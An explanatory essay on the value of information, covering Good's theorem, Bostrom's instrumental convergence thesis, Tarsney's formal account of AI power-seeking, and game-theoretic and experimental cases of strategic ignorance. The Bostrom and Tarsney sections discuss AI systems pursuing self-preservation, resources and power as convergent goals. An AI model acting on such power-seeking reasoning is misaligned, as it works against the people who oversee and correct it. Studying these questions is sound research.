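# Could good reasons for not knowing restrain a capable AI's search for information?

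## Why would agents with very different goals all want information?

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding with it than without it. If no other agents are involved and getting the information uses no resources, this value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence predict from this that a capable AI system would seek knowledge whatever its final goal, much as it would seek money or energy.

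Economists and philosophers have also collected cases in which a rational agent does better by not knowing a particular thing, mostly because other people would treat the agent differently if it knew. For example, a bank clerk who doesn't know the combination to the safe is of little use to a robber. How much such cases could limit a capable system's search for information depends partly on how strong the general reason for searching is.

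### A choice with and without a signal

An agent's utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the standard theory, in which a rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility. A signal is an observation, such as a forecast or a laboratory result, whose content the agent does not know until it looks. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation.

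Suppose an agent can choose a safe act, which yields 5 units of utility for certain, or a risky act, which yields 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. These utilities already account for the agent's attitude to risk. Before choosing, the agent can look at a perfectly reliable signal of whether the risky act would succeed. It then has four possible policies.

| Policy | If the risky act would succeed (0.4) | If it would fail (0.6) | Expected utility |
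|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe act | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always take the risky act | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Risky act on good news, safe act on bad | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Safe act on good news, risky act on bad | 5 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that cannot see the signal can choose only from the top two rows, and the best it can expect is 5. With the signal it can expect 7, so the information is worth 2, and the agent would give up anything less than that to get it.

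Most signals are less reliable. Suppose a forecast is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the risky act would succeed. The agent hears good news with probability 0.44, which raises the chance of success from 0.4 to about 0.73 and makes the risky act the better choice. After bad news the agent stays with the safe act. Its expected utility is now 6, so the forecast is worth 1. The forecast can still mislead the agent. With probability 0.12, the agent acts on a false good report and gets nothing, when it would otherwise have had 5. If the accuracy drops to 60 percent, good news raises the chance of success only to 0.5, which makes the risky act no better than the safe one, and the forecast's value falls to zero, the lowest it can be.

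### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the puzzle behind it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability that takes account of more evidence. On the view Ayer was attacking, a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some body of evidence. A horse's chance of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding it is then just as correct as its chance given everything anyone knows about the race. Good answered on practical grounds that people who use more evidence can expect to make better decisions. Before him, Frank Ramsey had sketched a proof in the 1920s in two manuscript pages that he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had printed a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J.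 Savage had proved a version in 1954.

Good's theorem concerns an agent that maximizes expected utility and can make an observation before it chooses, without giving anything up to do so. The agent's expected utility is at least as high if it looks before choosing as it is if it chooses at once.

1. Write P(e) for the probability that the signal will turn out to be e, and U(a, e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has seen e.
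2. An agent that does not look picks a single act, a\*, and performs it whatever e happens to be. Its expected utility is the sum, over every possible e, of P(e) × U(a\*, e). This holds because the agent's present beliefs are the weighted average of the beliefs it would have after each possible observation.
3. An agent that looks can pick a separate act for each e, and it picks the one with the highest U(a, e).
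4. The act a\* is still on the menu after every observation. So for each e, the act the agent picks does at least as well as a\* would have done.
5. Multiply both sides by P(e) and add up over all the possible observations. The sum for the agent that looks is at least as large as the sum for the agent that does not.

In symbols, with Σ for the sum over e:

Σ P(e) × [max over a of U(a, e)] ≥ max over a of [Σ P(e) × U(a, e)]

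Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, puts the same inequality in words by saying that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two sides are equal only when one act is best, or tied for best, after every observation the agent might make, as was the case with the 60 percent forecast. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to raise total income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country, or it can give each state the regime that suits that state best. The second plan cannot do worse, since any state for which the national regime was ideal can keep it.

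None of these steps depends on what the agent wants, so the inequality holds however the utility function ranks outcomes. The theorem therefore applies to agents with very different goals.

The point also applies to having a better signal rather than a worse one. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if, whatever losses are at stake, a person can reach any level of risk with it that they could reach with the other. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent test, which is whether adding random noise to the stronger signal could produce the weaker one. If it could, every agent that reasons by the rules of probability does at least as well with the stronger signal. The 80 percent forecast is the perfect signal with noise added, and having no signal is the extreme case, where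 the noise leaves no information. Most pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. A weather report is not a noisy version of an oil price, and which of them is worth more depends on what the agent is trying to do. Agents with different goals therefore agree that a less noisy version of a given signal is no worse than a noisier one, but they may disagree about what to find out.

### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

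The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to artificial agents in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. A very intelligent system might care only about counting grains of sand or calculating the decimals of pi. Even if final goals differ this much, the instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same things, because those things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These are convergent instrumental goals, and Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better technology, and resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence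 and power-seeking*, points out that being useful for many goals and being likely to be pursued by many agents are separate claims, which affects how much anyone can predict from the thesis.

Bostrom discusses information under cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning improves decisions, he argues, and "for similar reasons" agents will tend to value many kinds of information. He says "many" because he goes on to name a good number of exceptions.

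Some exceptions arise because knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to keep. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A fact that will never affect any of an agent's decisions is worth nothing to it, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. These exceptions limit how much an agent will bother to learn without making knowledge harmful, and the limit rises as sensors, memory and computation get cheaper.

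An agent might also have a final goal that includes being ignorant of certain facts, in which case learning them would be a loss for that agent. But if we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we have no more reason to expect it to value ignorance for its own sake than to value knowledge for its own sake, so such exceptions do little to weaken a claim about agents in general.

The remaining exceptions on his list are social: strategic commitments, signaling to others, and other people's preferences about what the agent knows. In these cases the harm comes from how others respond, so cheaper sensors don't remove it. In a footnote, Bostrom states the formal result that the value of information is never negative, and names two idealizations behind it that he thinks often fail in practice. One is that knowledge has no final value, meaning that the agent neither likes nor dislikes knowing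 for its own sake. The other is that agents are not transparent to each other, meaning that others cannot inspect the agent and adjust to what they find.

### Tarsney's formal version

Bostrom's case for convergence is informal, and his phrase "a wide range of final goals" is loose. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses definitions and proofs instead. His agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram in which some branching points are the agent's choices and others are chance events with fixed probabilities, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each policy the agent could follow yields a lottery, which is a list of the outcomes with their probabilities. The set of lotteries available to the agent at a given point in the tree describes everything it could bring about from there, and Tarsney defines the agent as having more power when that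 set is larger.

Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by imagining that a random process generates its utility function. The process must meet three conditions. It must be symmetric, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives a function as likely as the original. It must be regular, which means that every region of possible utility functions has positive probability. And it must almost surely produce an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will get their goals this way.

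Such an agent may face a choice between two situations, one of which offers more power. Greater power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose it as to decline it, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than not, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. By Proposition 1, greater power is strictly but not absolutely convergent when the larger set contains every lottery in the smaller set and at least one more. The extra lotteries can't make any agent worse off, since it can ignore them. For any extra lottery, there is also some utility function that ranks it above everything in the smaller set, as do all the functions close to that one. By regularity, those functions together have a positive probability, so the agent is more likely to choose greater power than to decline it.

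Proposition 2 reaches a stronger conclusion from a stronger assumption, that the smaller set lies wholly in the interior of the larger one. This means that from any lottery in the smaller set, the agent could move a little way in any direction and still be inside the larger set. Whichever lottery it would have chosen from the smaller set, it can now shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others gains by this, so convergence is absolute. Tarsney suggests money, energy and computing power as rough examples, since they can make an agent more effective at whatever it is trying to do.

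Free information fits this framework as long as the agent can ignore what it learns. Before looking, the agent has a set of acts, each with its own lottery. After looking, it can still follow the policy of performing a given act whatever it observes. Averaged over the possible observations, that policy yields exactly the lottery the act offered before. Every old lottery is therefore still available, and policies that respond to the observation may add new ones.

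The earlier example shows how this works for agents that disagree. Its three outcomes are A (the risky act succeeds), B (the safe act) and C (the risky act fails), worth 10, 5 and 0 to the agent in the table. An agent with the opposite preferences values them at 0, 5 and 10. Without the signal, this second agent takes the risky act and has an expected value of 6. With the signal, it takes the risky act only when that act will fail, and its expected value rises to 8. The signal is therefore worth 2 to each agent, despite their opposite preferences.

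Other agents would gain nothing from looking. An agent that likes B best always takes the safe act, and one that likes B least always takes the risky act. Leaving ties aside, symmetry makes the six possible rankings of A, B and C equally likely, and B is in the middle in two of them. So a third of randomly generated agents strictly gain by looking, and none lose. If the indifferent ones toss a coin, as Tarsney assumes, two-thirds of all agents will look. This is strict convergence without absolute convergence, as in Proposition 1. Proposition 2 does not apply, because agents could choose B for certain from the start, and an agent that likes B best cannot improve on that.

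Tarsney notes that agents that gain from information will also accept some loor risk to get it. The agent in the table can expect 7 if it sees the signal and 5 if it does not, so it would try to look even if trying carried a 28 percent chance of leaving it with nothing. He is cautious about how often real choices fit this pattern so neatly.

A separate line of research links knowledge to ability. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent cannot do well across a wide enough variety of simple tasks unless it has learned to predict fairly accurately how its surroundings will behave. One can recover this predictive model from the agent's policy, and the model must be more accurate for the agent to perform better or achieve more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general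 agents and to environments that are random or only partly visible to the agent. These theorems concern what a capable agent must already know about how its surroundings respond to its actions. They do not show whether it would seek further facts, such as what a rival intends.

### What the result takes for granted

Good's theorem is valid, so free information can do harm only if one of the theorem's assumptions fails. Several of these assumptions are easy to miss.

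- Looking is free in every sense, including time and missed opportunities. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines an agent that can always make one more free observation before it acts. If it always accepts, it never does anything.
- Looking leaves the world as it was. In an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms recalls, Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.
- The agent does not mind knowing. Schwarz gives the case of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who could first read a summary that names the villain. The summary would spoil the novel.
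- Every act that was open before the observation is still open after it, and the agent can perform that act whatever it has seen.
- The agent is certain that it will handle the news properly. It will revise its beliefs by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities it previously assigned on the supposition that the observation came out as it did, and it will then choose the best act by its present goals. Ulysses could not count on this with the sirens, whose song, in the example Skyrms uses, would have stopped him believing that the rocks were dangerous.
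- The possible observations do not overlap, and the agent can tell which of them it has made. Ahmed and Salow argue that a quick glance at a clock face without markings may fail this test.
- The agent does not treat its own choice as evidence about facts it cannot influence. On evidential decision theory, which does treat choices in that way, Skyrms shows that the theorem fails.
- Nobody else behaves differently because the agent has looked, or because they expect it to look.

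The last of these requires two terms from game theory. A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest expected utility possible given the other agents' policies. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* defines an equilibrium as a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. Good's proof compares two choices while holding everything outside the agent fixed. If other agents can tell whether the agent has looked, their best responses may change, and the comparison is then between two different equilibria. The agent can still choose the act it would have chosen in ignorance, but that act may no longer give it the same expected utility.

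## When does a rational agent gain by not knowing?

A rational agent can gain by not knowing something when other people would use its knowledge against it. The economist Thomas Schelling collected many such cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960), a book on bargaining and threats. They illustrate his more general idea that a bargainer can become stronger by losing an option or a channel of communication.

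*Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) recounts two of Schelling's examples of how losing options can help a negotiator. In one, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet, and would rather have $16,000 than no sale, has to accept $16,000. In the other, American officials are negotiating foreign aid. If Congress has fixed their terms by law and will not meet again in time to change them, the other government can see that pressing for more is useless.

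### Threats that cannot be delivered

Losing a channel of communication can protect someone from threats, because a threat has no effect on a person who never receives it. Schelling's simplest example is a child crying too loudly to hear a parent threaten to give him something to cry about. A witness in custody is safe from intimidation if nobody can tell him what false testimony to give, even if he can guess what would happen if he refused.

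Schelling also describes a motorist at a busy intersection where a policeman is directing traffic. If the motorist plainly sees the policeman's signal and ignores it, the policeman has to ticket him to protect the authority of the police. If the motorist avoids looking and takes a right of way he doesn't deserve, the policeman may merely think him stupid, and has little reason to stop directing traffic to fine him. Schelling adds that children are skilled at not catching a parent's warning glance, and that adults avoid asking permission when they expect a refusal.

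This protection works only if the person making the threat knows that it cannot reach its target. Otherwise he may make it, see no response, and feel obliged to carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off. Schelling applies this to soldiers facing a riot. Rioters can intimidate local police without saying anything, because the police will go on living among them. Troops from elsewhere are harder to threaten, but they also have to show that no messages are getting through. Schelling recommends that they keep moving, avoid eye contact and not react to jeers.

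The secret ballot blocks communication in the other direction. Voters know how they voted but cannot prove it, so nobody can tell whether a threat has worked, and threats are pointless. Secrecy has to be compulsory, because if voters were allowed to show their ballots, someone could force them to. The other side's ignorance protects voters, who give up no knowledge of their own.

A person who himself needs to be ignorant of something usually has to arrange beforehand not to learn it. As Schelling observes, no player can convincingly commit to forgetting what he already knows.

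### Looking first in a game of Chicken

The game of Chicken shows exactly how much utility a player can lose by knowing more. Ann and Bob drive toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the table, the first number in each cell is Ann's utility and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

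If neither driver can see what the other is doing, then in one equilibrium each swerves with probability one half, and they crash a quarter of the time. Against such an opponent, swerving gives a payoff of 3 or 1 with equal probability, and going straight gives 4 or 0. Both average 2, so neither driver can do better by changing policy.

Now suppose that Ann can see Bob's move before she makes hers, and that Bob knows this. If he goes straight, her best response is to swerve, since 1 is better than 0. If he swerves, her best response is to go straight, since 4 is better than 3. Bob therefore gets 4 if he goes straight and 1 if he swerves, so he goes straight and Ann gets 1. If she had been unable to see his move, her expected payoff would have been 2.

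To see where the loss comes from, suppose Ann looks in secret while Bob still swerves half the time. When she sees him swerve, she goes straight and gets 4, and when she sees him go straight, she swerves and gets 1, so she averages 2.5.

| | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can see | 2 | 2 |
| Ann looks in secret | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ann looks and Bob knows | 1 | 4 |

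The value of information to Ann therefore has two parts. Its decision value, what she gains by choosing better while Bob behaves as before, is 2.5 − 2 = +0.5. Its strategic effect, which comes from Bob changing his behavior because she knows, is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The total is −1. Good's theorem guarantees that the decision value of free information is never negative, but it does not cover the strategic effect.

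Ann's looking prevents crashes, which raises the two drivers' total payoff from 4 to 5. If she looks secretly, they share the gain equally. If Bob knows she looks, he gets the whole gain plus 1 unit that Ann would otherwise have had.

A secret look helps Ann only while Bob does not suspect it. Suppose he thinks there is more than a one in four chance that she can see him, and he expects her to go straight whenever she cannot. Swerving then brings him exactly 1. Going straight brings him 4 if she can see him, so it is worth more than 1 on average, even though he crashes if she cannot. If he thinks she might swerve without having looked, swerving could bring him more than 1, but the value of going straight rises by even more. Going straight is therefore his better choice in both cases.

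If Bob swerves half the time, a free and secret look would improve Ann's result, so he should expect her to take it. He would then go straight, whether or not she had looked. Ann is therefore better off being unable to look, but she needs Bob to know that she is unable. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) quotes Schelling's statement of this condition, that ignorance can help a player "if it is recognized and taken into account by an opponent".

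Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, also define the strategic reason for ignorance as one that arises when acquiring information signals to others that one has acquired it. According to *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020), Neyman proved in 1991 that information cannot hurt a player if the others are unaware that she has it.

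How much Ann loses by looking depends on what would have happened if she hadn't looked. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that a game can have several equilibria, and that the value of information then depends on which ones we compare. Chicken has two equilibria besides the even mixture. If both drivers already expected Ann to go straight and Bob to swerve, a look that Bob knew about would lower her payoff from 4 to 1. If they expected the reverse, she would get 1 either way, so the look would make no difference to her payoff. She never gains from a look that Bob knows about, though she would get 4 if she could visibly commit to going straight.

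In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, the political scientist Steven Brams examined the 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. He asked what happens if one player can foresee the other's choice and the other knows it. In six games, including Chicken, the player without foresight gets his best outcome and the player with foresight gets something worse than her best. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. His count compares how the two players rank the result. It gives only a rough idea of how often foresight does harm, because it doesn't show whether the player with foresight would have done better without it.

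### Rivals, negotiators and expert buyers

The same kind of loss occurs in markets. Bertschinger and colleagues discuss two firms that make the same product and must each choose how much to make. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the firms' combined output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

If one firm can see the other's output before choosing its own, the firm that moves first makes 6 units, as much as a monopolist would. The second firm's best response is to make 3. The price falls to 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. The second firm earns 7 less than it would if it couldn't see its rival's output. In that case it could still predict that its rival would make 4 units, so the decision value of seeing the output is zero and the whole loss is strategic.

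The second firm might wish it could ignore what it saw and make 4 units as before. But once its rival has made 6, making 4 would bring the price down to 2 and earn the firm 8, when it could have earned 9. The first firm knows this, so it can safely expect the second to cut its output. Bertschinger and colleagues say that the second firm cannot credibly ignore the information. In Good's proof, being free to act as if it had not looked is enough to protect an agent, but that freedom does not protect the second firm.

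A negotiator may also benefit from not knowing the lowest price she could accept. Suppose an owner would sell a house for as little as $80,000 and a buyer would pay up to $100,000. If the owner's agent knows the lower figure, and the buyer knows that she does, he can offer $81,000 and expect her to accept, because the alternative is no sale. Suppose instead that the owner has told her only that $95,000 is acceptable, and she can't reach him to ask about lower offers. She can't tell whether selling for $81,000 would be reasonable or disastrous, so she has good reason to refuse. A buyer who understands her position will offer $95,000. But if the buyer could pay only $90,000, her ignorance would prevent a sale that would have benefited both him and the owner.

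Not knowing the other side's position can help or hurt a bargainer. Schelling thought it could help, because the informed bargainer would have to make concessions to avoid a breakdown. Conrads and Irlenbusch review experiments with mixed results. In 1960, Siegel and Fouraker had buyers who knew both sides' profits negotiate with sellers who knew only their own. The sellers tended to do better, though the difference was not statistically significant. In 1982, Roth and Murnighan found that people made lower offers to opponents who did not know how much money there was to divide. Ignorance seems to help a bargainer when it keeps her from making concessions, but to hurt her when she can't tell that an offer is bad.

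An expert buyer has a different problem, because sellers may become wary of him. Suppose a seller owns some old paintings, half originals and half copies, and can't tell which are which. An original is worth $1,000 to her and $1,100 to a buyer, and a copy is worth $100 to her and $200 to the buyer. If the buyer can't tell them apart either, then at a price of $600 per painting, the buyer and seller each gain $50 per painting on average.

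A buyer who was secretly an expert would take only the originals at that price, gaining $500 on half the paintings, or $250 on average. But if the seller knows he is an expert, she will realize that she loses $400 whenever he accepts. She might then ask $1,050, which splits the gain on an original equally. She can't offer him copies at a lower price, because he would say every painting was a copy. The known expert gains $50 on half the paintings, or $25 on average. His expertise has a decision value of +$200 and a strategic effect of −$225, so he would do slightly better if he and the seller were equally ignorant.

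He would do even better by hiding his knowledge. Schelling mentions a related tactic, in which a rich buyer uses a go-between so that the owner of a painting or a right-of-way doesn't learn who wants it.

An agent can also benefit from how others respond to its knowledge. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) find eight games in which both sides benefit if one can predict the other well enough and the other knows it. They use one of these games to explain why Israel did not attack Iran's nuclear facilities between 2012 and 2015. In their model, Iran is better off developing weapons whatever Israel does, and Israel prefers to attack if Iran develops them. Without prediction, Iran develops weapons and Israel attacks, which is the second-worst outcome for Iran and the second-best for Israel.

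If Iran knows that Israel can see what it is doing, it can expect an attack if it develops weapons and none if it holds back. Iran prefers to hold back, which gives Israel its best outcome. Even without seeing Iran's actions, Israel would have attacked if it expected Iran to develop weapons, so all of Israel's gain comes from the effect on Iran. The historical explanation depends on the preferences Brams and Kilgour assigned to the two governments, but the model shows that an agent can sometimes gain by letting others know how much it sees.

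### Do people see the advantage?

Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, tested in the laboratory whether people would give up free information, a choice that may seem too odd for many to think of. They showed pairs of participants two games, one of which the pair would play. Each participant chose whether to find out, for free, which game it was. Before play began, the experimenters told each participant whether the other had chosen to find out.

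In one version, both games gave the players common interests. In another, both gave them conflicting interests. In the third, one game gave them common interests and the other gave them conflicting interests. The researchers compared the same people's choices in different conditions and also compared the choices of different groups.

A simple example, with payoffs that are not from the experiment, shows why ignorance might help when there is one game of each kind. Bob decides whether to join Ann in a venture. If he stays out, both get 0. If he joins, Ann can share the proceeds or grab them. The two games are equally likely, and Bob doesn't know which one they are playing.

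| | Ann shares | Ann grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Common interests | Ann 4, Bob 4 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Conflicting interests | Ann 4, Bob 2 | Ann 5, Bob −6 |

If Ann doesn't know which game they are playing, she will share, because sharing brings her 4 and grabbing only 2.5 on average. Bob then expects 3, so he joins. If Ann knows, she will grab whenever their interests conflict. Bob then expects −1, so he stays out and Ann gets nothing. Ann can therefore make it safe for Bob to cooperate by visibly refusing to find out which game it is.

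Kandel and colleagues conclude that their participants understood that giving up information could lead the other player to be more cooperative. The pattern of the participants' choices matched what the researchers would expect from rational players. However, the experimenters made this easier by offering ignorance as an explicit choice and announcing it to the other player. Outside a laboratory, people have to think of the option themselves and then convince others that they really do not know.

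Other experiments suggest that many people are slow to see the advantage. Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, studied a game in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money and a responder then makes his own demand. In games of this type, both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole sum. A responder who sees a large demand does best to settle for what is left, so the proposer can safely ask for nearly everything. The responder could avoid this by committing in advance not to see the demand. Participants learned to do this only after substantial time, and the division of the money became more equal as they learned.

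*When Curiosity Kills the Profits* (Jamison and Karlan, 2005) reports an auction experiment in which bidders earned more when they did not know how much the item was worth to the other bidders. When participants could choose between auctions with and without this information, half still chose to have it. One explanation Jamison and Karlan consider is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of situations with unknown probabilities.

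The mere opportunity to look can change how others behave. Conrads and Irlenbusch describe an experiment by Poulsen and Tan in which a proposer offered a division of money and a responder stated in advance the least he would accept. In some rounds, the proposer could look up this minimum for free. Responders then demanded more than when proposers could not look, much as Bob goes straight when he thinks that Ann can see him. Two-thirds of the proposers who could look did so and offered exactly the minimum, while the rest offered half.

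Conrads and Irlenbusch ran an experiment with 592 participants in Cologne. A proposer chose between two offers, and a responder could accept the chosen offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. One offer was always better for the proposer, and chance determined whether it was better or worse for the responder, who always knew which. When it was worse for the responders, they often rejected it if the proposer also knew this, but accepted it almost every time if the proposer had no way of knowing.

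This advantage has a different source from Ann's in Chicken. Accepting any offer paid the responder something, so a responder who cared only about money would have accepted every offer, whatever the proposer knew. Ignorance helped the proposer because responders cared about intentions and were more willing to forgive a bad offer from someone who could not have known it was bad.

Responders were somewhat forgiving even when the proposer had chosen not to find out. They were more forgiving when they could not tell whether the proposer had chosen ignorance or had tried to find out and failed. In another version of the experiment, responders never learned whether the proposer had looked, so staying ignorant could not influence them. Few proposers in that version chose to stay ignorant.

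## What conditions must hold before knowledge does harm?

A rational agent benefits from ignorance only when several conditions hold at once. One is that other people are aware of what the agent knows.

### Others must know or suspect

The usual way to show that information can hurt is to compare two games, one where a player has the information and one where she does not. Neyman (1991) objected to this comparison in *The Positive Value of Information*. All the players know which game they are in, so moving from one game to the other changes what the others believe about her as well as what she knows. Neyman instead put both situations inside one larger game, so that only the player's own information differs between them. He proved that, in this setup, a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if only her information improves.

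Chicken shows how this fits with Ann's loss. Suppose Bob again thinks there is more than a one in four chance that Ann can see him, and so goes straight. Ann then swerves and gets 1 whether or not she can see him, because even if she can't, she expects him to go straight. Bob's suspicion lowers her payoff even if it is false. An agent with a reputation for finding everything out therefore gains nothing by secretly holding back.

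Others must also believe that the agent's information is accurate. Bertschinger and colleagues discuss a game, analyzed earlier by Bagwell, in which a follower gets 4 if she can't see the leader's move and 2 if she sees it perfectly. If there is even a slight chance that she sees it wrong, she can treat any unexpected observation as a mistake. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is then the one where she gets 4. But there are also equilibria in which the players randomize, and these change only gradually as errors become more common, so a small chance of error does not reliably protect her.

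Partial ignorance, too, helps only if the other party can see it. Suppose a seller names a take-it-or-leave-it price for an object whose value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer doesn't know the value but can choose a test that tells her something about it. Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-optimal learning and monopoly pricing*, worked out the best test for the buyer when the seller can see which test she uses but not the result. This test is imprecise, and it spreads her possible estimates so that, over a wide range of prices, lost sales cancel whatever the seller would gain by charging more. He therefore earns the same at any price in that range, and in the equilibrium that is best for her, he charges the lowest.

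Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021), in *Learning Before Trading*, studied the same problem when the seller cannot see how the buyer learns. Even if learning is free, there are several equilibria. In the best, the buyer learns everything, and in the worst, she uses the same vague test as before.

| What the buyer learns | Can the seller see which test she uses? | Price | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
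| Her exact value | Yes or no | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| The result of the vague test | Yes | about 0.2 | about 0.3 |
| The result of the vague test | No | about 0.715 | just over 0.04 |

Compared with full knowledge, the vague test gives her more than twice as much if the seller can see that she is using it, and about a third as much if he can't. In the hidden case, she would want to learn more at most prices, but not at 0.715, because she already knows from the test whether her value is above or below that figure. The seller can therefore charge 0.715 without prompting her to learn more. Ravid and colleagues also show that if private learning has a cost, the result approaches this worst equilibrium as the cost shrinks toward zero.

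### Interests must partly conflict and partly coincide

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Let v be the highest average payoff that Ann can guarantee herself, however Bob plays. An extra signal that reaches Ann alone cannot lower v.

1. Before she has the signal, Ann has a policy that guarantees v.
2. With the signal, she can still follow that policy by ignoring what she sees. Against each of Bob's policies, it yields what it yielded before.
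3. The signal gives Bob no new policies, so Ann's old policy still guarantees v. The best guarantee she can find with the signal is therefore at least v.

These steps work in every game. Zero-sum games are special because, by the minimax theorem, each player's equilibrium payoff is exactly the amount that player can guarantee. Ann's equilibrium payoff therefore cannot fall either, even if Bob knows all about her signal.

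In Chicken, Ann can guarantee herself 1 by swerving, whether or not she looks. Without looking, she gets 2 on average, because Bob also wants to avoid a crash and sometimes swerves. A signal that only she receives can lower her average payoff to 1 at worst, because she can still swerve. Such a signal can't hurt a player who is already getting no more than she can guarantee.

This protection disappears if Bob learns the same thing. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, give a zero-sum example. Ann picks top or bottom while Bob picks left or right, in one of two equally likely situations. In both situations, Bob pays Ann 1 if the result is top and left. In the first, he also pays her 1 if it is bottom and right. Otherwise he pays nothing. If neither player knows which situation they are in, Ann can expect 1/3. If she alone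 knows, she can expect 1/2. If both know, she can expect only 1/4, because Bob can avoid paying in the second situation by picking right. An agent whose discoveries leak to its opponent may therefore have reason not to make them, even in a zero-sum game. Lehrer and Rosenberg show that information shared by both players in such games can help or hurt a player by any amount, and can alternately help and hurt as more is revealed.

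Information is also safe when one outcome is best for everybody, as when two friends want to meet and neither cares where. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) consider games in which, given the players' information, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other they could reach. They prove that this combination is an equilibrium result, and that no equilibrium with less information is better for anyone. The friends could still fail to meet, but they have no reason to refuse information that would help them. Decisions by a single agent, where Blackwell's theorem applies, are a special case.

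Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If players disagree about which of a set of possible payoffs is best, then some game with those possible payoffs has a player who prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. This doesn't mean that most games with those payoffs have such a player.

Information can be safe even when interests diverge and everyone can see who has learned what. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* considers an employer who publicly tests job applicants before they decide how much education to get. If there are only two types of applicant and the employer cares about education only for what it reveals about them, the test never hurts the employer, provided the players settle on the equilibrium that is best for the employer. The test can hurt the employer when there are three types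 of applicant and three possible decisions about them.

### The ignorance must be visible and must last

Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, study players who can publicly refuse to look at information that someone offers them. In one example, a government agency needs one of two kinds of internet service, each equally likely, and publishes a report that lets bidders work out which one. A small company can invest in the right technology before the auction, which would let it make a low bid. A large company only has to decide whether to bid high or low. The small company's payoffs are as follows.

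| | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Small company reads the report and invests | 3 | 1 |
| Small company does not read it and does not invest | 2 | 0 |

The large company does best to bid low if it expects its rival to invest and high if it expects no investment. The small company therefore gets 1 if the large company knows it has read the report and 2 if the large company knows it hasn't. Reading the report while the large company bids high would raise the small company's payoff from 2 to 3, so the report's decision value is +1. The strategic effect is −2, because the large company's switch to a low bid reduces that payoff from 3 to 1.

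The small company would like its rival to think it hasn't read the report, and then read it. The rival knows this, so it won't believe a promise not to read. Taneva and Wiseman suggest that the small company could submit its bid before the report comes out, or immediately afterward. Ignorance has to last only until the choice is made, so choosing early is one way to guarantee it. Their general model requires each player's decision about whether to look to be irrevocable and visible to the others. Otherwise, looking would never be worse than not looking.

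Taneva and Wiseman prove that players who are free to refuse information can all end up worse off than if they had been required to look at it. This can happen because someone who wants only to maximize the players' payoffs may have to change the information she offers so that all of them are willing to look.

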